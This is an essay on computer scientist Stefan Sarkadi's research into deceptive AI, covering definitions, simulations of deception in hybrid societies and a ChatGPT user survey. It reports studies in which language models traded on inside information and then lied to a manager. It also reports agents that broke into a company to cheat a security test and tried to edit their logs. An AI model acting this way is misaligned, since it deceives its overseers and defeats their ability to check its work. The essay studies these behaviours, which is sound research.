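# Stefan Sarkadi on the dangers of deceptive AI to society and how to govern it

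## What Sarkadi means by deceptive AI and why he thinks it harms society

"Deceptive AI" is a loose term for AI systems that lead people, or other machines, to believe something false. It covers programs that lie on purpose, if any do, as well as chatbots whose fluent mistakes readers take for fact. Researchers disagree about which of these count as deceptive. This matters in practice because society guards against deliberate lying differently than it does against systems that mislead unintentionally.

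Stefan Sarkadi, a computer scientist at the University of Lincoln, mainly studies deceptive AI. He argues that humans and machines are coming to share one society, in which deception can erode trust and corrupt shared knowledge. He thinks the members of that society can best defend themselves by checking on one another.

Sarkadi took his first degree in philosophy at the West University of Timișoara in Romania, then a master's in cognitive science at Edinburgh and a doctorate in computer science at King's College London. His King's profile, *Stefan Sarkadi*, describes his thesis, *Deception*, as the first full computational treatment of deceptive machines. He later taught at King's and is now associate professor in AI for defence and security at Lincoln, according to the HIDE Lab, which he leads. His own list, *Publications*, includes a 2019 paper on software agents that deceive by modelling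 each other's beliefs, simulation studies such as "The Evolution of Deception" (2021) and "Self-Governing Hybrid Societies and Deception" (2024), and a 2023 study of attitudes to deceptive AI at work. His essay "Deceptive AI and Society" appeared in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* in December 2023. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) credits that essay with the distinction between intentional and unintentional AI deception.

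Sarkadi sets all this work in what he calls a hybrid society, where humans and machines both act as agents and adapt to each other. A small example would be an online marketplace where people and bots write reviews, read each other's reviews and adjust their behaviour. In the abstract of a 2024 talk with the same title as the essay (I3S, *3IA PhD/Postdoc Seminar séries*, 2024), he grants that "deceptive AI" can mean many things, and ties all of them to the hybrid society and to how humans represent themselves.

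### A definition that turns on intent

In 1977 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception by listing its forms: causing someone to acquire a false belief, to keep one, to lose a true one, and so on. In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, Sarkadi (2024) finds the list useful but agrees with the communication researcher Timothy Levine that a list of behaviours is not a definition. He wants a functional definition, which states what deception is for. He defines deception as an intentional process in which a deceiver tries to make a target believe that something is true when the deceiver believes it is false, or false when the deceiver believes it is true, to reach some further goal.

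Whether an agent is deceiving in this sense depends on what it believes, even if that belief is wrong. A chatbot that repeats an outdated figure deceives nobody, since it has no contrary belief to hide. A seller who thinks a car is faulty but praises it to get the sale is deceiving the buyer, even if the car turns out to be sound. In the model that Song and colleagues use, deceivers may send information that is "false, true, or anything in between", as long as it leads others to false conclusions.

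To do this reliably, a deceiver needs some idea of how the target will interpret a message. Psychologists call the ability to represent and reason about another's beliefs and wants theory of mind, and they have described two ways it might work. A person might keep a store of beliefs about what others believe, or use their own reasoning as a model of someone else's. Sarkadi favours a hybrid, in which the store supplies the premises (what the target believes, wants and intends) and the simulation shows what the target would conclude from them. The deceiver can then start from the conclusion it wants the target to draw and look for a message that, added to what the target already thinks, will produce it.

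Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception without reference to the deceiver's mind, as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. If a model has learned to agree with its users' mistakes because agreement earned it high ratings, Park and colleagues can call that deception, while Sarkadi would first have to know whether the model believes the user is wrong. The great advantage of their definition is that an observer can apply it without knowing what the model believes. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in its summary of the paper, records the objection that deception may require beliefs, goals and intentions, and that a language model may only be playing the role of someone who has them.

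Other definitions also leave out intent. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), borrows from animal signalling theory and defines deception as inducing false beliefs that benefit the system. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. His test requires an account of those conditions, but no theory of the machine.

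### Two kinds of deceptive machine

Sarkadi's definition of deceptive AI requires intent, so he needs a separate category for systems that mislead without it. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with four co-authors, distinguishes the two by analogy with the old contrast between strong and weak AI.

The first kind is the autonomous deceiver, a machine that deceives as humans do. It forms beliefs, deliberates, models its target and acts on a motive of its own. Sarkadi excludes scripted chatbots and what he calls "clueless" stochastic parrots, a common term for language models that string words together without grasping their meaning. His examples are mostly conceptual, such as the machine in Alan Turing's Imitation Game that tries to make a judge take it for a human, but in his 2019 work he built simple reasoning agents that used theory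 of mind to deceive. The HIDE Lab treats more capable deceivers as a future possibility, warning that tools that already manipulate people may become fully autonomous.

Systems of the second kind mislead because of how people perceive them, which the media scholar Simone Natale calls banal deception. In *Deceitful Media*, Natale argued that AI involves forms of deception even "in the absence of deliberate misrepresentation". In *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) describes these forms as part of how media technologies normally function, whereas earlier theories looked for a lie or a fault. For example, a voice assistant's name and warm tone can encourage its owner to treat it as a person.

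The division between banal and intentional deception is blurry, because a person may intend to deceive even when the machine does not. Zhan and colleagues write that designers can set up the context of an interaction so that it plays on users' biases. A designer who does this knowingly, for profit, may well meet Sarkadi's definition of a deceiver, with the machine as the instrument. Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi come closer to making this point in an earlier paper, *Deceptive AI Ecosystems* (2023). They separate three layers in the excitement around ChatGPT: the program makes statements without knowledge behind them, somebody exaggerates its abilities to market it, and users then deceive themselves into thinking that it thinks and talks as they do. Only the marketing, which is done by humans, looks like deception in the strict sense.

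The 2023 paper is also inconsistent about whether ChatGPT intends to mislead. It states that ChatGPT does not intentionally mislead anyone, but one paragraph earlier it describes the program arguing with a user "with the intention of misleading and coercing" them into accepting an error. This may be a slip of wording.

### Whether language models belong only to the second kind

Zhan and colleagues assign language models to the second kind without reservation. They write that these systems lack the cognitive modules to understand the meaning or effects of their statements, and cannot form a theory of mind. On their account, ChatGPT is a "bullshit" machine, in the philosophical sense of speakers who talk without regard for whether what they say is true, whereas a liar has to know the truth in order to hide it. But the paper sets aside the question of whether machines can deceive deliberately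 and studies how people perceive ChatGPT's answers, so it assumes this classification and does not test it.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a test, because they put language models in situations where deception would benefit them. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which a few hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players, the crewmates, before the crew finishes its tasks or votes the impostors out. Copies of Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, played every role in groups of four to eight. Each copy learned its role privately, wrote out its thinking and chose its moves. Whenever someone reported a body or called a meeting, the survivors talked for three rounds and then voted. Milkowski and Weninger wanted to see what the impostors, who had a reason to mislead,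 would do without being told to lie.

The players rarely lied outright. Google's Gemini model classified their misleading statements and labelled 91.2% of them equivocation, meaning vague or hedged statements that are technically true. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%; the rest were missing or impossible to classify. Equivocation was more common in games where more players were ejected, but no type of deception predicted who won.

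Sarkadi could take some comfort from this. Milkowski and Weninger attribute the pattern to training, which penalises plain falsehood and rewards plausible, agreeable speech, and they doubt that it amounts to deliberate manipulation. The 91% is also poor evidence of intent, because equivocation dominated the labelled speech of crewmates as well as impostors, and crewmates have nothing to hide. The choice of model may partly explain why deception didn't help the players who used it. In a similar text-based murder game that Park and colleagues discuss, talk did shift the votes, and GPT-4 regularly beat the weaker GPT-3.

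The second experiment poses a harder problem for Sarkadi's argument. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models manage a firm's share portfolio. The public advice was to hold, but the model also had inside information about an imminent merger. It decided whether to trade, reported its reasons to a manager, and then answered a direct question about whether it had known of the merger beforehand. It was never prompted to use the inside information or to hide that it had. The researchers tested seven open models under four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure, with 100 runs for each combination. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the decision and wrote the report.

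| Outcome | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the inside information (all runs) | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Gave a deceptive report (runs with such a trade) | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception under questioning (all runs) | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| The same, under "existential" pressure | 36% | 87% |

Teamwork made models break the rule about twice as often, which led to more lies, but it hardly changed how often a model lied once it had broken the rule.

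One recorded run comes close to meeting every clause of Sarkadi's definition. The manager, Amy, asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it had known about the merger. The model reasoned in private that she was in effect asking about non-public information, and that it had acted on some. It wrote, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response," and then told her that its algorithms had spotted the company's potential. The private text contains what the model takes to be true, what an honest answer would reveal to Amy, the different belief it is trying to give her, and its purpose, which is to keep an improper trade hidden.

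Such behaviour also occurs outside simulations of office life. In *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*, Santos Paulo (2026) reports that in July 2026, during a test of their security skills, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat, then tried to edit their activity logs to make it seem that they had followed the rules. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at Toronto, told her that models now conceal what they do because "they know if they're honest then they won't get to achieve their goal".

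Sarkadi could reply by citing Peta Masters, a co-investigator in his lab, who says in the article that the important thing to remember about AI is that "it doesn't know anything" and works on statistical probabilities. On this view, the trading model's private reasoning is only more text. Human writing is full of guilty traders, and the trading scenario itself dates from 2023, so a model that continues the story of a trader under pressure will produce a guilty trader's thoughts. Sarkadi could add that his definition requires an architecture with persistent beliefs and a working model of the target, and that a transcript cannot establish either.

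That reply has force, but it is not enough to support the strong claim. Masters herself says in the same interview that the model "knows that it needs to please you" and that deception emerges from its training data as a tactic for reaching a goal. Onyame and colleagues provide stronger evidence. When they trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading, persistent deception by teams fell from 62% to 30% of runs. A further round of training, in which a smaller honest model guided each model's own answers, reduced it to 15%. If the models had only been repeating a familiar story, training on unrelated examples of honesty should not have reduced deception so much. A defender of the role-playing view can still answer that the training changed which character the model plays. But that character then has stable dispositions that carry over from one situation to another,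 so it is hard to tell from outside whether the model is playing a deceiver or is one.

The percentages deserve less weight than the pattern because they come from a single simulated scenario, an automated judge, and open models released in 2024 and early 2025, well behind the best systems of late 2026. The results do not show how often current systems deceive in use, but they make it hard to maintain that language models, as a class, can only mislead by accident. Sarkadi's distinction works better when applied to individual episodes than to whole systems. The same model may misstate the dose of a medicine with no aim at all, and may lie to a manager on purpose when it has a goal and something to hide. His own recent work leans this way. Song and colleagues write of autonomous systems "increasingly capable of generating and disseminating deceptive information at scale", and their model represents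 machines only by the strategy they follow.

### From false beliefs to damaged societies

Sarkadi is concerned with how deceptive AI affects society as well as the person who believes a particular falsehood. He and his co-authors use the term "deceptive AI ecosystem" for the loop in which people adapt to misleading machines, companies adapt their products to people, and norms, markets and regulation respond and shape the next machines. He thinks harm accumulates as this loop repeats. His papers contain three arguments of this kind, which are set out below more formally than he states them.

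The argument about trust starts from Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people normally believe what others tell them unless something in the context seems wrong. This habit saves effort but makes people easier to deceive. Sarkadi reports that watching for cues such as fleeting facial expressions detects deception only slightly better than chance. Chatbots make the problem worse because they are fluent and sound confident. Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi also cite earlier research in which users believed chatbots more when they seemed more human. Users therefore rely too much on the system, check less, and pass its errors on. In the extreme, the three researchers expect a community to lose its shared trust.

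Research on human deception supports the opening premise. Extending it to machines is plausible, and the work on human-like chatbots gives some support for doing so. The final step, from many misled individuals to a less trusting society, is an assumption. Sarkadi begins his 2024 paper by stating that AI-enabled deception is already degrading societal trust, but he offers no measurement of it. The argument also contains a tension. Successful deception depends on people continuing to trust, and trust falls only when they find out. Misplaced trust and lost trust are therefore separate harms, and reducing one can worsen the other, because people who learn to allow for deception are safer but also more suspicious. Song and colleagues, drawing on Sarkadi's earlier simulations, say that agents restore cooperation by making this allowance when they decide how far to trust strangers, and that doing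 so is mentally demanding.

The second argument concerns how users think. Zhan and colleagues draw on psychologists' distinction between System 1 thinking, which is quick and relies on mental shortcuts, and System 2 thinking, which is deliberate and critical. They say banal deception works by keeping people in System 1 and giving them no reason to switch to System 2. A conversational format helps because it encourages people to treat the program as a person. They add that developers of such technology aim to optimise its effect on users. In *Exploring the “Banality” of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) make the related point that design once influenced people through visible interface tricks but now does so through default settings, automated suggestions and the conversation itself, where the influence is harder to notice and easier to accept.

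Calling this a threat to autonomy is an interpretation of Sarkadi's argument. In these papers he applies "autonomous" to machines that act on their own reasons, and his claims about users concern bias, over-reliance and uncritical thinking. Inferring a loss of human autonomy from those claims requires another premise, roughly that a choice is less a person's own when it rests on beliefs that someone else's design discouraged them from examining. Tarsney's standard could supply this premise, since he calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Even with that premise, quick and uncritical use of a tool doesn't by itself reduce autonomy, since people use calculators this way without losing any. The harm requires that the ease of use hide errors or someone else's interests. The account of quick thinking draws on established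 psychology, but the claim that developers aim at this effect is an assertion about their motives, and the papers contain no evidence for it from inside a company.

Sarkadi's third argument is that deceptive AI damages shared knowledge. He draws on the Tragedy of the Digital Commons, which Gian Maria Greco and Luciano Floridi described in 2004. In the original tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by adding one more animal to a shared pasture, but all of them bear the harm, and the grass disappears. Shared information invites similar behaviour, because an agent that posts a useful falsehood keeps the benefit while everyone who relies on that information is left with a less reliable source. Machines can post such falsehoods in bulk with little effort. Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi add a feedback effect, in which errors circulate between ChatGPT and its users, who pass them on to others as fact.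 They also ask how developers can make sure that models learn from accurate information when the origins of the training data remain unclear.

The comparison with a pasture is imperfect, since reading a false article does not use it up. But readers do become less able to tell good entries from bad without too much effort. That loss is real, and the incentive behind it is the best-argued step in the case. In his 2024 paper, Sarkadi describes the tragedy as the work of AI agents that "maliciously exploit and pollute" information, which only the first kind of deceptive machine, the calculating deceiver, could do. The 2023 paper applies the same name to ChatGPT, which it describes as having no malice. Information can be polluted without malice, but the difference matters because penalties influence calculating deceivers directly and careless chatbots only through the people who build and use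 them.

Sarkadi argues that deception threatens self-government as well as polluting knowledge. People who enforce their own rules need to know who has kept them and who has only pretended to, and deception undermines that knowledge. The argument is persuasive, but reasoning alone cannot show how much deception it takes to make self-government fail, or whether people adapt before it does. Sarkadi studies these questions with computer simulations, in which deception can break cooperation down.

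## Simulations of how deception spreads and what contains it

In *The evolution of deception*, Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) simulated a society that already punishes people who take without giving. They wanted to know whether deception destroys cooperation there and what kind of policing could bring it back.

### How the simulated society works

The model is a public goods game. Each of five players can pay 1 into a common pool, which is tripled and shared equally among all five, whether or not they paid. If four of them pay, everyone receives 2.4, and the fifth player, a free-rider who paid nothing, ends up 1 better off than the rest. The pool stands for shared knowledge, and paying in means sharing truthful information.

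The groups of five come from a population of 100 agents, each of which follows one strategy at a time. Cooperators pay in, defectors openly refuse to, and deceivers refuse while posing as cooperators. Loners stay out of the game for a fixed income of 0.3. Pool-punishers and peer-punishers both punish defectors. Pool-punishers pay a fee in advance to support a central enforcement body, while peer-punishers pay only when they punish an individual defector after the game. Neither can punish deceivers, because deceivers look like cooperators. Only interrogators can catch them, and they pay both to investigate other agents and to punish the deceivers they find. Cooperators also pay a small tax, which rewards the agents that do the policing.

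Every simulation starts with 100 defectors. After each game, agents may copy the strategy of someone who earned more, and occasionally they switch at random. Under strong social learning, an agent always copies the better strategy, however small the difference in earnings. Under weaker social learning, small differences have less influence on the choice. Sarkadi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 games for each setting and averaged the results.

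Deceiving has two costs in the model, both taken from a psychological account called interpersonal deception theory. Cognitive load is the effort of keeping up the act, and leakage is the trail of clues that may give the deceiver away:

- cognitive load = number of agents to convince × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)
- leakage = number of interrogators × (1 − skill) × penalty for deception

"Skill" is the deceiver's communicative skill, a number between 0 and 1 for how well it deceives. The researchers set skill at 0.5 and the penalty at 0.8. Trust is the share of the population that does not openly defect. The formula includes it because, according to truth-default theory, lying is easier where people expect honesty. The model multiplies the total by 4/99, the chance that any given other agent is in the same group of five.

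In a population of 60 cooperators, 10 interrogators, 10 pool-punishers, 10 defectors and 10 deceivers, the payoff formula counts 79 contributors among the 99 other players, so each player draws 3 × 79/99, or about 2.39, from the pool. A deceiver has 90 agents to convince and trust is 0.9, so its cognitive load is 90 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.5. Its leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. After scaling, the two together reduce its payoff by only 0.34, to about 2.05. A cooperator contributes 1 and is taxed 0.02, which leaves it with about 1.37.

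The interrogators do worst. Each spends about 1.5 investigating the 70 agents who are or seem to be cooperators and punishing the deceivers among them. It finishes at about −0.06, so it would have done better as a loner. If interrogators replaced cooperators one for one, it would take about 52 interrogators to stop deceivers from earning more than cooperators. Even then, an interrogator would earn only about 0.73, roughly half as much as a cooperator. In a society where agents copy whoever earns more, few would remain interrogators for long.

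### Six games and one success

Sarkadi and colleagues ran six versions of the game, changing which strategies were available. In the last two, they merged the policing roles. A pool-hybrid interrogator investigates deceivers and supports the central body against defectors, while a peer-hybrid interrogator investigates deceivers and punishes defectors case by case. The table gives each group's average share of the population in each game. "Cooperators" includes everyone who contributes, including the police, and the remainder are loners.

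| Game | Policing | Cooperators, strong learning | Free-riders, strong learning | Cooperators, weaker learning | Free-riders, weaker learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pool- and peer-punishers, no deceivers | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 2 | The same, with deceivers | 0.195 | 0.618 | 0.193 | 0.618 |
| 3 | Pool-punishers and interrogators | 0.187 | 0.594 | 0.187 | 0.592 |
| 4 | Peer-punishers and interrogators | 0.203 | 0.599 | 0.202 | 0.601 |
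| 5 | Pool-hybrid interrogators | 0.134 | 0.602 | 0.139 | 0.601 |
| 6 | Peer-hybrid interrogators | 0.77 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.493 |

Without deceivers, peer-punishers take over almost the whole population and cooperation is nearly complete. Deceivers ruin this arrangement because nobody can punish them. In a society of peer-punishers with no defectors, trust is at its maximum, so the formula deducts nothing for deceiving, and the first deceiver's payoff is about 1 higher than everyone else's.

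Under strong learning, adding interrogators in game 3 reduces deceivers from 29% of the population to 21%. But open defectors rise from 32% to 38%, and the total number of free-riders hardly changes. The researchers had predicted that each of the four remedies would restore cooperation under both kinds of learning. Only one of those eight predictions came true, the one for peer-hybrid interrogators under strong learning.

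Even in that successful case, peer-hybrid interrogators make up 74.2% of the society on average and plain cooperators only 2.8%, so nearly everyone who contributes also polices. The interrogators' share varies widely, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

The published formulas suggest why the remedy depends so heavily on strong learning. Suppose that all 100 agents are peer-hybrid interrogators and one becomes a plain cooperator. The cooperator pays a tax of about 0.02. Each interrogator pays almost the same amount to check on the cooperator but gets back a small share of the tax, so it ends up about 0.0002 ahead. If agents always copy the better earner, this advantage is enough to stop the cooperator from spreading. If they sometimes ignore tiny differences, a second cooperator can easily appear. Interrogators then pay twice as much for checking, cooperators earn more than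 they do, and policing declines until deceivers can return.

The weak point is therefore the honest member who contributes but leaves the policing to others. The game builds on a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, which could deal with such members through second-order punishment, a penalty for those who do not help to punish. Sarkadi and colleagues replaced that punishment with the tax. The interrogators have a tiny lead only because the tax and the cost of an investigation are both 0.5; a tax of 0.49 would reverse it. This fits the researchers' finding that a higher tax produces more peer-hybrid interrogators in game 6.

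### From the model to policy

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that societies should avoid centralised regulation of public knowledge and let members investigate and punish one another. The gap between 0.134 and 0.77 makes the simulations' support for this advice look stronger than it is. Both hybrid institutions investigate deceivers in the same way, individually and after the game, and differ only in how they punish open defectors. The comparison therefore does not test centralised against decentralised policing of deception.

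The centralised version also loses largely because of how its fees work. Each pool-hybrid interrogator pays 0.7 in every game, even when there is nobody to punish, while a peer-hybrid interrogator pays only for the cases it handles. A real regulator can spread its costs over everyone it serves, but in the model each enforcer bears the full fee, and a cooperator pays a tax of about 0.02. The researchers found that a severe enough penalty for deception begins to help the centralised version, but it has to exceed 800, a thousand times the normal setting.

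The model also omits several of the harms that worry Sarkadi. It represents deceivers exploiting shared knowledge, but their false information does no more damage to the pool than a defector's silence. Trust falls only when agents defect openly, so a society full of deceivers still counts as fully trusting. The simulations therefore cannot support his claim that deception erodes trust, although the researchers draw that conclusion from them.

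The model's interrogators also never punish an honest agent by mistake, although checking one lowers their payoff. Yet Sarkadi and colleagues discuss the danger of too much suspicion. In their 2019 work on software agents, which they cite, a very sceptical interrogator could draw a false conclusion from a truthful message. A society in which three-quarters of the members investigate the others would run that risk constantly.

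The most serious problem is that interrogators can contain mediocre deceivers but not highly skilled ones. When communicative skill reaches 1, the term (1 − skill) is zero, so both deductions from a deceiver's payoff disappear however many interrogators there are. A deceiver then always earns at least 1 more than a cooperator. Sarkadi and colleagues report that deception takes over at maximum skill even in game 6, but this follows from the formula and needs no simulation. By the same formulas, a lone deceiver in a society made up entirely of peer-hybrid interrogators would earn more than they do once its skill passed about 0.68. The machines Sarkadi fears most are the highly skilled ones that could out-think the people investigating them.

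Sarkadi's later writing adds to the problem. In his 2024 paper on deception analysis, he suggests that a machine's communicative skill might correspond to its computing resources, which developers can keep increasing. He also describes a rival psychological theory that lying takes no more mental effort than telling the truth. If that theory is right, the cognitive-load term should disappear, and the deceiver in the example above would earn about 2.23 instead of 2.05.

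Sarkadi and colleagues reply that honest AI could match the deceivers. Machines capable of complex reasoning might work as editors and investigative journalists, or assist human ones, and so keep the deceivers' effective skill below 1. The proposal is sensible, but the 2021 model cannot test it because it gives interrogators no skill level. On the calculation above, honest machines would also have to keep the deceivers' skill below about two-thirds, which is much harder.

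The strategies do not distinguish humans from machines either. The simulated agents learn strategies by copying whatever works and apply them mindlessly, yet the researchers say they are not concerned with machines that deceive in this way. The model can still be informative about incentives, which may act on people and machines alike, but "hybrid society" is the researchers' interpretation of it.

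Experiments with language models give some support to the part about incentives. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents competed in bidding and adapted under the pressure. Even when nothing steered that adaptation towards deception, Gemini's written reflections showed it choosing to deceive in 80% of turns, and Qwen's in 60%. *When Agents Lie* tested three frontier models in six repeated games and found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and act against its public announcements almost every time in another, which fits the idea that the rules of a game matter more than the character of the players.

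The second experiment also shows a limitation of the 2021 model, which treats all agents alike. When different models played together, some treated public announcements as binding and others as empty talk. This mismatch produced gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. In a society of people and several kinds of machine, such misunderstandings could do harm even if nobody set out to deceive.

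Sarkadi and colleagues call their study a proof of principle and suggest calibrating it against data on how often people lie, which show that a few people tell most of the lies. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report Sarkadi co-wrote, likewise warns that anyone who applies such models has to check the models' assumptions about what agents want, know and can do. The 2021 results show that ordinary punishment can fail once free-riders learn to disguise themselves, but they are too sensitive to costs and learning rules for a government to use them to decide which institution to build.

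### Smarter investigators and spiteful deceivers

Sarkadi's later simulations address some of these gaps. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) gives investigators abilities of their own. Its agents have different levels of theory of mind. An agent at a low level reasons about what another agent believes, and an agent one level up also reasons about what the other believes about it. Investigators must be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. Deceivers then gain by moving up too, and the two sides chase each other in a cycle.

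Even if honest AI could match deceptive AI, as hoped, that would not be enough in this model, because investigators have to stay a step ahead and any lead is temporary. The HIDE Lab itself warns that research on machines that model other minds could end in such a race. The weaker side may still be able to cope. Song and colleagues cite recent work by Nitay Alon, Sarkadi and others in which agents limit the damage done by adversaries who reason at a higher level than they do. Song and colleagues add that this works only if agents care solely about their own earnings.

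*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) examines that condition by modelling lies, bullshit and deception together. According to Song and colleagues, it found that deception becomes evolutionarily stable only when agents want to do better than others. Evolutionarily stable means that once deception is common, rare alternatives cannot displace it. Fines that make deception unprofitable will stop an agent that cares only about its own income, but an agent that wants to beat others may accept a fine if its target loses more. Song and colleagues conclude that deceivers who are willing to harm others at their own expense are probably impossible to deter. This matters for policy because a fraudster and a hostile state running a disinformation campaign may react very differently to the same penalty.

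In "Self-Governing Hybrid Societies and Deception", Sarkadi (2024) returned to public goods games and asked whether societies whose members have limited ability to adapt can avoid a Tragedy of the Digital Commons, and how well they withstand large-scale deceptive attacks. Song and colleagues cite this paper for the finding that wariness towards strangers restores cooperation. Societies would then depend less on catching and punishing deceivers.

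### Honest machines and investigating machines

The 2026 network study by Song, Sarkadi and Han is the first of these models to give AI a distinct role. They placed 900 agents on a network and let them deceive, tell the truth, or investigate, which means telling the truth and giving up some payoff to verify what others say. With the main settings, a deceiver gains 0.1 from meeting a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from meeting a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 from meeting an investigator, because only the investigator gives up payoff to check. Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. The population therefore tends to cycle. Deceivers spread when most agents tell the truth, investigators spread when deceivers are common, and truth-tellers replace investigators once deception is too rare for checking to be worthwhile.

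Song and colleagues then added committed agents, which represent AI systems and never change strategy. Some always told the truth and others always investigated. They were tested in three networks: a square lattice in which each agent has four neighbours, a scale-free network in which a few agents have very many connections, and a fully connected population. The table shows where each intervention had its strongest reported effect on the agents that could still change strategy.

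| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Deceivers among the rest | Committed investigators | Truth-tellers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |

Committed truth-tellers made deception more common over a broad range of numbers, because they gave deceivers a steady supply of victims who never fought back. Committed investigators made deception less common by making it less rewarding, which allowed ordinary truth-tellers to prosper. Beyond a certain number, the effect of either kind weakened. In the scale-free network, a committed share of 1% or 2% was enough to cause a large shift. This matters because researchers often use such networks as a simple model of societies where a few members are much better connected than the rest.

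This refines Sarkadi's 2021 proposal. Flooding a platform with truthful chatbots would not be enough and might backfire, but machines that check and challenge claims could help. The study also avoids the problem from 2021, when interrogators lost money and gave up, by assuming that its investigators continue whatever the cost. This is a reasonable assumption for machines, provided that a company or government is willing to keep paying for them.

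Song and colleagues also report that penalties for exposed deceivers did not stabilise truth-telling. This result is not evidence against punishing deception, because their payoff formula multiplies the deceiver's loss by (1 − penalty), so a harsher penalty makes the loss smaller. With the main settings, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.8 reduces the loss from 0.15 to 0.03.

The good results for investigators depend on another generous assumption, that investigation is perfectly reliable. The committed machines reason no better than the other agents and never have to outwit a skilled deceiver. The study therefore shows what reliable investigators could do for a network, but it does not show whether anyone can build them while deceivers are also improving.

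## What surveys and interviews show about public attitudes

In the most successful of Sarkadi's 2021 simulations, about three-quarters of the population investigates everyone else. Real people may be less willing to investigate, and may not object to every lie. Sarkadi has studied both questions by asking people about their experiences and opinions, most recently in the study of ChatGPT users that he, Zhan and colleagues published in October 2025.

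### How ChatGPT users react to misleading answers

Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had noticed it giving deceptive answers. In about four minutes, they reported which kinds of misleading answer they had met, how often they checked answers, whether they thought ChatGPT was worth talking to, and who they held responsible when it misled them. The researchers then interviewed 12 of them, including a chef, a solicitor and a retired man, for about half an hour each.

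The interviews took place in January and February 2024, after the survey, which the paper does not date. The survey asked which version of ChatGPT people used, but the paper does not report the answers. In a 2024 draft, Zhan and colleagues wrote that most interviewees used "plain versions of GPTs", and one interviewee complained that ChatGPT had no information from after 2021. The findings therefore describe chatbots nearly three years older than those of late 2026, which can often search the web.

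Respondents complained most often about over-simplified answers (53.64%). Outdated information came second, at 42.27% in the paper's text but 104 people, or 47.27%, in its chart. Factual errors were reported by 39.55%, misleading implications by 26.82% and invented stories by 16.36%. Half of the respondents had encountered such answers while using ChatGPT for research.

Many of these complaints are about poor service more than false beliefs. One interviewee got "yes or no or very little information", and another never got ChatGPT's code to run. Both could see that something was wrong. Interviewees were more troubled by answers that were partly right, a category the survey did not include. A marketing manager who asked for the leading thinkers in her industry received a list that mixed real people with made-up ones. This is much closer to what Natale means by banal deception, because the real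 names make the false ones believable.

The survey also misses the most successful deception, since people who believed a false answer and never found out could not report it. The researchers included only people who had noticed deceptive answers, so the results cannot show how common the experience is.

After finding out that ChatGPT had misled them, 54.1% of respondents continued to use it, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. The real share who stop is probably higher, because anyone who had quit more than six months earlier could not take part.

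The interviews show why people's trust in ChatGPT and their use of it can change independently. Four interviewees lost trust when they noticed errors. Three trusted it more as they discovered what it did well, and others' trust changed little, in some cases because they had never expected it to be right every time. Two of the three whose trust grew, a university lecturer and a robotics engineer, had also sensibly cut back on using ChatGPT for tasks it had done poorly.

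This complicates the argument that deceptive AI erodes trust, though there were too few interviews to tell how common the pattern is. The researchers also studied trust in a product. They did not measure whether people stop trusting one another and their institutions, which is Sarkadi's larger worry.

Interviewees said clear explanations, visible sources and disclaimers on sensitive topics helped them decide how much to trust an answer. Several trusted ChatGPT more with language tasks than with politics.

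Some of the survey's statistical findings are weaker than the paper suggests. Zhan and colleagues ran many tests, so they decided to accept a result only if its p-value was below 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern that strong less than once in 200 tries. The link between often encountering deceptive answers and finding ChatGPT less worth talking to is right at that limit, and the difference between men and women in cutting back is above it, at 0.006. Zhan and colleagues also write in the abstract that education affected whom people blamed, but that effect had a p-value of 0.039 in the 2024 draft and does not appear in the journal's table of results. The strongest link is that people who found ChatGPT worth talking to were more likely to keep using it, which is unsurprising.

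The figures on checking matter most for Sarkadi's proposal that members of society police deception themselves. Only 8.64% of respondents always checked ChatGPT's answers, while 44.09% did so occasionally. Most interviewees checked when the stakes were high, which is reasonable, but checking is hardest for people who don't know the subject. The solicitor said he checked almost every answer, but admitted that on unfamiliar topics he "would take [ChatGPT's response] as the truth". The simulated agents investigate and punish strangers, which is harder than looking up a chatbot's claim.

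### Whom users blame and what rules they want

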